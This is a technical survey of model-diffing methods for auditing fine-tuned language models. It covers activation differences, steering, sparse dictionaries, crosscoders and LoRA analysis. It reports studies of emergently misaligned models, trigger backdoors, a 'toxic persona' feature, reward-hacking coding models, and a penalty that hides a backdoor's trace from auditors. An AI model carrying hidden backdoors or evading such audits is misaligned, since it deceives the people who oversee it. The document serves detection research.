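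Words from the prompt can appear in the answer, so the team used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked among the top 16,384 for all three. The vector's length also affects the result, so they rescaled it to the length of a typical activation, tried 30 multipliers from 0.5 to 200, and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent set of words. That choice is rather noisy, since the chosen multipliers correlated at only 0.46 to 0.65 when the team repeated it with other language models. Selecting for coherence could also make a meaningless vector look meaningful, but the two models' average activations, which served as controls, gave far fewer relevant words than the difference did.

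### Adding the difference back

The third reading uses the difference as a steering vector, which an analyst adds to the activations while the model runs. Minder and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model unrelated prompts and added the vector at every token, as strongly as they could without making the text incoherent. The answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data in subject and format.

This can reveal a preference that reading the training data would not. Other researchers had fine-tuned one of the test models, Qwen2.5 7B, on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, an effect known as subliminal learning. The training data contained only numbers, but the ten highest-ranked Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

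The readings were less complete for a Gemma 3 1B model fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents containing false tips for baking cakes. Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 0.52 and ranked the Korean words for "art" and "science" lower. The request for a joke produced the heading "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". These outputs make the subject obvious, but they don't reveal which tips the model had learned or that the tips were false.

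For emergent misalignment, the difference between the subject of the fine-tuning data and its content is crucial. One model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and its Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". A model fine-tuned on sound financial advice might well give the same list. Only the steered text, which included the question "Triple the risk to make returns?", showed the recklessness. The usual comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data can separate subject from content.

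Steering here is also weak evidence that the difference is sufficient for a behaviour, because the team added the difference to the fine-tuned model, which already contained fine-tuning's other changes. Adding it to the base model would be a stricter test.

### A blind test with an AI agent

People who know what a model was trained on can easily read too much into a list of words, so Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 that did not know the training objective. They tested the agent on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. The organisms were fine-tuned from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and one was the cat model.

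The agent received the top 20 tokens from the logit lens and from Patchscope at each position, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It could then send five prompts of its own to both models before describing the training objective. Competing agents received only the unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts but could send up to 50 of their own. Another language model, which was given the true objective, graded each description from 1 to 5.

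| Agent | Broad objective (grade 2 or higher) | Details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| ADL readings, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| ADL readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent's success clearly came mostly from the readings, since the agent that sent no prompts still far outperformed the one that sent 50. But a grade of 2 was easy to earn. For the false-fact models, the agent only had to identify the topic, and for emergent misalignment, either the topic of the training data or the fact that the advice was bad. A higher grade for emergent misalignment required both, plus the exact kind of data and the general misalignment that resulted. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably detected misaligned training data or anomalous behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The method is therefore much better at identifying what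 a model was trained on than at describing how it now behaves.

For five false-fact organisms on each of two models, the team also used the raw pretrained model for comparison instead of the chat model that fine-tuning had started from. The difference then included all of the chat training, and the trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. An analyst without the exact starting model can still try this method, although most other comparisons need that model.

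### Why fine-tuning leaves a constant trace

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing "cakes" whatever the input. It then doesn't need to infer the topic from the text, and the training data includes no other topics on which this would make its predictions worse.

To test this, they ran the same text through both models and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation component along the difference direction with the base model's value. They then measured the change in loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. If the explanation is right, the replacement should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data, where the constant shift improves predictions, and lower it on ordinary text, where the shift makes them worse.

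The experiment tested three false-fact organisms for each of three models. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, as predicted, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B.

The control helps to explain the exception. Random directions are too weak a baseline, so the researchers ran the base model on chat data, picked two tokens at random and used the difference between their activations. This difference probably lies among the directions that the model uses. Replacing the component along such control directions generally had almost no effect, but in Gemma it raised the loss noticeably. Fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the base model's that inserting the base model's value along *any* direction was disruptive. On ordinary text, the real difference had about as large an effect as the controls, so the experiment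 can't show whether the trace itself helped or harmed Gemma there. On the fine-tuning data, the real difference still had a much larger effect than the controls.

This is good evidence that the models use the direction to predict text like their training data. It does not show that the direction is necessary for emergent misalignment, because the experiment measured loss on documents about false facts and did not measure whether the models gave harmful answers.

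The team tried to prevent the trace by subtracting the components along the five differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Substantial traces remained in all three models they tested, and the agent did worse on only one of them. The trace did not depend on LoRA, since full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces.

### Broad training and mixed data

The overfitting explanation implies that more varied training should leave a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of chat training. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. These were hard to interpret because the developers' training data is not public.

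Training on a broad professional domain gave results in between. The team examined three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical images, food or remote sensing. The trace was almost absent, yet the agent that sent no prompts still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The first agent did worse when it was allowed five prompts. It could send only text, so it asked the models about imaginary images and lost track of the correct ideas it had taken from the readings.

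In a more direct test, the researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in unrelated web text from the start. Adding one unrelated text for every ten documents (1:0.1) already reduced the trace substantially. At 1:1, the agent's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the controls at 1:0.1, but the model also absorbed less of the false information. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of that information.

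Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow model organisms may be unrealistic test cases. Developers train real chat models on varied data with many objectives, so an unwanted tendency that arises in training would probably leave a fainter and more scattered trace. An interpretability method that finds a planted tendency in a narrow organism may succeed only because the model represents its fine-tuning topic, such as cakes, even when the topic is irrelevant. The standard models for studying emergent misalignment share this weakness because each was fine-tuned on a single kind of bad advice.

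This is an objection to using narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for other models. It matters less to a company that has fine-tuned a model on one narrow dataset and wants to know what changed, because the method works best on such models.

### Later tests of the realism argument

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the argument with 61 organisms built on two models of about a billion parameters. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They instilled each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, one version might be easier to interpret because it had learned the quirk better.

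Even so, the readings varied widely. The most realistic version inserted the quirk into the model's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This version was usually among the hardest to read by steering, and it was also hard to read with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The version with the Italian preference was an exception when read with the logit lens. Retraining on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the spread. These results support the doubts about narrow organisms and mean that a faint trace does not imply a weak behaviour.

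Distillation made the quirks even harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues trained a model from a different family on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time for these student models, compared with 41.1% for model organisms trained directly. The researchers suggest this is because the student learns the quirk from otherwise ordinary answers, which lack the unnatural style of purpose-made training data.

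Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing disagree with those of Minder and colleagues. With equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, the accuracy of activation oracles fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The logit lens did tend to reveal less in the mixed versions, though many of its scores were too low to compare. Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues computed differences from chat data instead of the first words of web pages, and they held the strength of the quirk constant. Some of the fading that Minder and colleagues saw may therefore have come from weaker learning, particularly in Llama. This explanation is less convincing for the other two models, which kept most of their false beliefs.

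The advice on how to build better model organisms conflicts too. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which used models trained on medical questions, recommends leaving chat data out. It favours using preference training instead of training on example answers, then merging the weights partway back towards the base model. Its measures of realism correlated with how easily auditors could uncover the behaviour, but it did not show a causal link. For now, success on organisms made by a single recipe is only limited evidence that a method works more widely.

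### Fine-tuning that hides the trace

Someone who deliberately tampered with a model may also have trained away the trace an analyst would look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied this with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. One of their models, based on Qwen3.5-4B, mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and in none of its answers to prompts without it. They then trained a second version with a penalty whenever the probability of a whale-related word on a prompt without the trigger rose above one in a million.

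They compared several readings by how high the best whale-related word ranked among 72,558 candidates. One used the method from *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' logits on ordinary text instead of their activations, and ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raised their logits the most. Another used J++, a refined Jacobian lens that gives more weight to the kinds of context in which the lens works well.

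| Reading | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation difference, Jacobian lens | 22 | 616 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 2 | 368 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 |

The ordinary backdoor left a trace on text where the model never mentioned whales, so these methods can find behaviour that normal testing would miss. The choice of lens made a large difference for this backdoor, but neither Jacobian lens consistently improved results on a backdoor that switched off refusals. A relevant token near the top of a list is also easier to notice when the analyst already knows the answer. The J++ list for the whale model began with "houston", "whale", "wh" and "whatsapp", and an analyst without a hypothesis could easily have overlooked it.

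The penalty pushed the whale words far down every list in the table, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the backdoor. A similar model, trained to mention whales when a prompt was about classical music, did so on 80% of such prompts with the penalty and 79% without it. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try steering or an agent, which might have recovered some sign of the backdoor. But their result means that an analyst can't rule out a backdoor just because a model's average activations look normal on ordinary text. Comparing the weights still exposed the whale backdoor, since that method doesn't depend on how the model processes a particular text.

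## Finding new or changed features with sparse dictionaries

The average difference between two models' activations is one vector at each position, which combines everything that fine-tuning changed. A model trained on bad medical advice may have started to favour medical topics, take risks lightly and refuse fewer requests, and the average doesn't separate these changes. A sparse dictionary is meant to separate them by splitting each activation into a few features out of many thousands, so that an analyst can compare the two models feature by feature.

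### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a limited number of parts. Each feature j has a decoder vector dⱼ, which is the direction it contributes, and a strength fⱼ, which depends on the activation x:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + bⱼ)

reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant vector

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

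Training sets all the vectors and constants. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a dictionary has the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation from the first two features at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or from the third feature alone at strength 2, with a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent, so people, or another language model, name the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is most active.

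### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used such a dictionary to compare models. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's pre-training. They then ran 44 test questions through the original GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions, each fine-tuned on obviously bad answers in one domain. They ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning and kept the top 1,000.

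A rise in activation doesn't show that a feature causes anything, so the team tested each candidate by adding its decoder vector to the original model's activations. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, raised the steering strength of each as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and kept the ten most effective. The feature that steered most strongly had the tenth-largest rise in activation, and others in the final ten ranked 340th, 401st and 573rd. None of the nine features with the largest rises made the final ten.

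The strongest feature, which the team calls the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones that make those answers more likely. On this account, the misalignment spreads because these characters also behave badly in other ways.

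The evidence for this account is fairly good, but no single feature explains the behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, and no single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any fine-tuned model. The team also ranked, selected and tested the features on the same 44 questions, which biases the results in favour of the chosen features, although these also had effects on a broader set of prompts.

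The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the main misalignment test.

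The team quickly reversed the broad misalignment. They trained a model misaligned by insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice instead brought the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so broad misalignment can fade while more of the narrow habit remains.

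Wang and colleagues point out that this was an easy audit because they already knew the behaviour, a grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. But the result doesn't seem peculiar to GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared features in four open-weight models and found that misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their baseline. Training also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, which would be missed by ranking features only by how much they increased.

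### When the dictionary no longer fits

OpenAI trained a dictionary on a model before fine-tuning, then applied it to the fine-tuned models. Reusing the dictionary is convenient, but it has no features for anything new that fine-tuning introduces, and it may describe the fine-tuned model less well.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows that fine-tuning can change feature strengths much more than raw activations. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, including mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and compared activations before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity never fell below 0.96. When he passed the same activations through a frozen autoencoder and compared the feature strengths, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after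 training on logical inference.

A cosine similarity of 0.96 still leaves room for a sizeable change in the activations. For two vectors of equal length, the difference between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.96) = 0.28 times as long as either one. Features also switch on and off at thresholds, so even a meaningless shift can change which ones are active. The fall in the feature scores therefore may not mean that fine-tuning rewrote many concepts. A random shift of the same length would show how much of the fall comes from this threshold effect. Without that comparison, the scores are a reason to look closer but don't measure how much the model has changed.

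Stage-wise diffing deals with the poor fit by fine-tuning the dictionary too. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Bricken and colleagues (2024) start with an autoencoder trained on the base model and continue training it in three stages:

1. the base model on the fine-tuning data
2. the fine-tuned model on the base data
3. the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data

A feature that changes in the first stage may only reflect unfamiliar text, because that stage still uses the original model. A feature that appears only in the last stage, which runs the fine-tuned model on the new data, is more likely to come from fine-tuning. The method reuses an existing dictionary, so there is no need to train one from scratch, but it requires the fine-tuning data or similar data.

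### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary from both models at once. It reads the two models' activations on the same text and computes one strength fⱼ for each feature, but gives the feature two decoder vectors, one for each model. The original version has this loss:

loss = ½ × ‖base error‖ + ½ × ‖fine-tuned error‖ + μ × sum over features of fⱼ × (‖base vector‖ + ‖fine-tuned vector‖)

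The errors are what the reconstructions miss, and μ sets the price of using features. If a feature helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, its base vector has no use and should shrink towards zero. Analysts therefore sort features by the relative lengths of the two vectors:

score = ½ × (1 + (fine-tuned length − base length) ÷ the larger of the two)

The table applies this to four invented features, using the cut-offs from later work on Gemma.

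| Base length | Fine-tuned length | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | shared (0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | base-only (0 to 0.1) |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.98 | fine-tuned-only (0.9 to 1) |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | none of these |

The last feature exists in both models but contributes more to the fine-tuned one. Features like this are easy to overlook in a search for new ones. The persona features in GPT-4o also existed before fine-tuning and became more active after it.

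### Features that only look new

Early crosscoders produced many features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced most of them to the training loss. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found two ways the loss's penalty on vector lengths makes features falsely appear to exist only in the chat version.

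In "complete shrinkage", a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The base vector reduces the reconstruction error only slightly, by less than it adds to the sparsity penalty, so training pushes the vector to zero. The concept then ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a different feature for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and a vector of length 1 in both models. A shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the loss. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature together add 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so the loss is no lower with the shared feature. The team found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

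Their test, Latent Scaling, takes a feature that looks new and asks how much of it is already in the base model. It finds the multiple β of the feature's fine-tuned contribution that best fits each model's activations:

β for a model = the value that minimises the sum over texts of ‖β × fⱼ × fine-tuned vector − that model's activation‖²

ratio = β for the base model ÷ β for the fine-tuned model

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The researchers also fitted the feature separately to the crosscoder's errors and to its reconstructions. A high ratio in the errors points to shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstructions points to decoupling. Most of the 3,176 features classed as chat-only in the original crosscoder failed these checks.

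To reduce the problem, Minder and colleagues replaced the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts. This method doesn't reward shrinking a vector, and describing one concept with two features uses two of the kept activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features that remained were genuine. Many were easy to interpret, including features for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

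The team then tested whether the features matter by adding them to the base model's activations, running the rest of the chat model from there, and measuring how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Among the highest-scoring features, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while the bottom half closed only 6%. With the original loss, the score did not identify the important features at all.

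Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different texts. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, which makes a familiar concept look new. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning creates the opposite problem, because a crosscoder can miss the change entirely. BatchTopK favours features that help reconstruct both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. A feature for a small shift towards reckless advice would contribute little to reconstruction, so it may never be selected.

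Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, made three changes to correct this. They set aside 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. They also added a term that asks these features to predict the difference between the activations, without help from the shared ones:

delta loss = ‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − sum over reserved features of fⱼ × (fine-tuned vector − base vector)‖²

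Finally, they had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran all the answers through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to show what it learned, which makes the difference between the two models easier to detect.

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, six of them emergently misaligned, and steered each with its three highest-scoring reserved features. In all ten, at least one of the three features controlled the trained behaviour or was clearly related to it. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six of the ten, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five.

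In the misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder separated two changes that an average would have mixed. One feature drove harmful answers, and adding it to the base model produced misalignment. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a weaker effect, so there is better evidence that the feature is sufficient for misalignment than that it is necessary. The other feature controlled refusal: adding it made both models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The results were less clear for the model with a hidden preference for cats, where steering the base model produced affection for animals in general.

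Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of zero, but their figure is the share of organisms in which a method found no useful feature, which is a miss rate. They also checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The reserved features all had nearly equal vectors in the two copies, as they should. Comparing the original with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test.

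### Signs that a dictionary is misleading

The first thing to check is how much the dictionary leaves out, because the missing part can affect behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder's reconstructions explained 72% to 80% of the variance in activations. Minder and colleagues tested the effect of the missing part by transferring the chat model's reconstruction error and comparing the result with transferring its features. The error reproduced the chat model's predictions slightly better over full responses, but the features did much better over the first nine tokens. A crosscoder may therefore explain how an answer begins but miss much of what follows, which is a serious gap if the model starts producing harmful text partway through.

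A feature can also be an artifact of one training run. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it on the same data with a different random seed. Rare features tend to vary more than common, clear ones, and a narrow fine-tune may well depend on rare ones. To check for this, an analyst can train a second dictionary and look for a feature with a similar decoder vector and the same effect when steered. Dictionary size also matters, since one or two important features split into about six related ones when Kassem and colleagues used a dictionary about six times larger.

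Labels are the easiest part to get wrong, because people usually write them after reading only the strongest examples. A feature labelled "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. Barez and colleagues suggest training a probe for the concept and looking for texts where the probe activates and the feature doesn't. OpenAI tested its toxic-persona label on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. The feature's peak activation was higher on a random jailbreak that asks for a persona than on a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. These results support the label much better than a few striking quotations could.

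### When a dictionary is worth the cost

For a model fine-tuned on one narrow dataset, averaging activation differences is the better first step. Kassem and colleagues compared their features with the best published results of the Activation Difference Lens. A language model tried to guess the training objective from each feature's top examples and the answers produced by steering with that feature. It did about as well as the Lens on false facts and emergent misalignment but worse on the preference for cats. Training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens. The Lens needs only 50,000 to compute its differences, although its steering and its agent require additional computation.

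A dictionary makes more sense than averaging when fine-tuning has changed several things at once. Averaging showed no clear trace of ordinary chat training, but in the same kind of comparison the BatchTopK crosscoder learned separate features for different kinds of refusal. A dictionary can also isolate a feature that is active on only a few texts, which an average over thousands of texts would dilute.

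Comparing feature strengths takes much less work if someone has already published an autoencoder for the base model, as Google has for its Gemma models. The comparison then only requires running both models, and the same autoencoder can be reused for many fine-tuned versions.

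## Reading the weight change itself

Average differences and sparse dictionaries both depend on the text an analyst runs through the two models, but the weights are the same whatever the prompt. With both models, an analyst can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones to get everything that fine-tuning changed, though for a model with 14 billion parameters the result can be 14 billion numbers. Low-rank adapters are the easiest case, because their structure limits what the change can do.

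### A steering vector with a switch

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, so the output becomes Wx + ΔWx. LoRA builds ΔW from two thin matrices and a fixed scale s, and *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) gives the usual formula, ΔW = s × BA. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. With the scale absorbed into b:

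(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (a · x) b

The dot product a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only ever add a multiple of b. Suppose a = (1, −1) and b = (3, 4):

| Input x | a · x | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 3) | −2 | (−6, −8) |

In each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix write directly to the residual stream. An adapter on either one acts as a steering vector b, with a learned vector a that determines when the adapter adds b and how strongly. On a matrix that reads from the residual stream, such as the query matrix, b stays inside the layer and has no direct meaning as a direction in the stream.

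Higher-rank adapters can behave in much the same way. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options, using a rank-64 adapter on one MLP output matrix. They recorded the vectors the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage. Almost all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was using roughly one of the 64 directions available to it. A steering vector trained in place of the adapter generalised at least as well on most tasks.

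An adapter whose switch is always on can still produce conditional behaviour. In another of the team's experiments, a constant vector added at the last token made the model make risky choices only when the prompt contained a trigger. The vector seems to work by changing the attention heads' queries, since the trigger lost its effect when the researchers restored those of the base model. An analyst who finds no trigger in an adapter's switch can't conclude that the behaviour has no trigger.

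### Nine adapters that cause emergent misalignment

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-one adapters to make an emergently misaligned model easier to interpret. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice with only nine adapters, each on the MLP output matrix of a different layer. The model still gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.25% of the time. Nine numbers, one per adapter, described the state of everything fine-tuning had added at each token.

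The team sorted the model's answers into four groups by whether they were medical and whether they were misaligned, then trained simple classifiers to tell the groups apart from the nine numbers. Accuracy was modest, between 60% and 69%, but the classifiers' weights were more informative. Only two adapters had much weight in distinguishing medical from non-medical misaligned answers, while six mattered in distinguishing misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. These weights came from the tokens where fine-tuning had most affected the model's predictions, which might have exaggerated the pattern. But the researchers later got almost as clear a result by penalising the classifiers for using many adapters.

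Steering with each set of adapters separately supported this division. Soligo and colleagues conclude that six adapters contribute to general misalignment and two specialise in medical misalignment, leaving one without a clear role. So the model learned something specific to its training data as well as a general tendency towards misalignment. This comes closer to stating what each adapter does than most results obtained without a circuit, but it doesn't explain how later layers turn the vectors the adapters add into harmful answers.

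### The same direction in different fine-tunes

The researchers also looked for a misalignment direction in the activations. At each of the model's 48 layers, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of misaligned answers and subtracted the average for aligned answers. When they added the resulting vector to the original chat model at one of the middle layers, up to 50% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating one of these directions from the nine-adapter model reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to 1%.

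The team also took a direction from the nine-adapter medical model and ablated it from a different model, which was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports and had 336 adapters of higher rank. Misalignment fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. The two models therefore depended on much the same direction, despite their different data and very different adapters. Most likely, the direction already existed in the chat model they started from, and fine-tuning made both models rely on it. The remaining 4.5% suggests that the overlap is incomplete.

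A trained adapter's b vector does not point in this direction. Soligo and colleagues trained a model with a single rank-one adapter, which was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Its b vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the activation direction at the same layer. Two random directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1 ÷ √5,120 = 0.014, so the overlap is larger than chance but tiny.

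One of the team's two proposed explanations is that both vectors contain the relevant direction along with a lot of noise. To test this, they removed the activation direction from b, and misalignment fell by 30%. That is a large effect for a component that makes up only 0.04² = 0.16% of b's squared length. Removing the direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, but this result is less informative about the adapter because the removal also deletes whatever the chat model itself puts along the direction.

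The other explanation is that the two vectors differ where they enter the model but have similar effects later. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but a later layer that adds up the entries of its input produces the same result for both. The researchers steered the model with each vector and compared the changes in later activations. The cosine between these changes reached 0.42, much higher than for random vectors. They call this initial evidence of convergence. The similarity may partly reflect the outputs alone, since the last layers represent the coming words, and any two vectors that make the same words more likely should cause similar changes there.

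Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. When they retrained a steering vector with new random seeds, the vectors had low cosines with one another. A low cosine between two models' weight changes is therefore poor evidence that the models learned different things, and it is better to compare what the changes do. *An Emergent Mirage* raises broader doubts about this line of work. It reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment and suggests that some of the behaviour may reflect quirks of the data and the evaluation.

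### Why training favours the general solution

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why models fine-tuned on bad medical advice also give sexist answers or call for AI to have power, when giving bad medical advice alone would fit the data. In a talk on this work, Soligo reported cosines above 0.8 between activation directions from different misaligned models, so the models seem to learn much the same broad solution. An earlier update from the team, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they produced a narrow solution for comparison.

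Simply mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model became broadly misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. To bring general misalignment down to zero, the team had to dilute the bad advice to one part in about twelve, and then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. They succeeded by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the chat model on other subjects

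Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, the average of −log p over the tokens the model should produce. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the chat model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers made narrow and general versions of a steering vector, a rank-one adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all at layer 24, and compared each matching pair.

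They called a solution efficient if it achieved a low loss with a small change to the parameters. To measure this, they multiplied each trained change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their best loss, and even then the general solutions reached a lower loss.

To measure stability, they mixed each trained vector or matrix x with noise y that was perpendicular to it:

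x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 0.8 of the original and adds 0.6 of the noise. If the two have the same length, the result does too, so a rise in loss comes from the change of direction. The loss rose faster for the narrow solutions. In another test of stability, the team continued training a narrow model without the KL penalty, and it became broadly misaligned. Adding the penalty to a general model eventually makes it narrow, but the researchers consider this less surprising because the penalty pushes hard against a solution that already fits the data.

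One of the researchers has suggested why the general solution might fit even the medical data better. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical before giving bad advice, and cross-entropy penalises its occasional failures heavily. Suppose a general model always gives the expected bad token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 0.6 nine times out of ten and 0.001 the tenth time. Its average probability is higher, but so is its loss, at 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.15. A commenter on the update objected that language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat a question as medical when in doubt. The team has not established that such failures occur. It may matter more that every question in the training data is medical, so behaving badly elsewhere does not increase the general model's loss.

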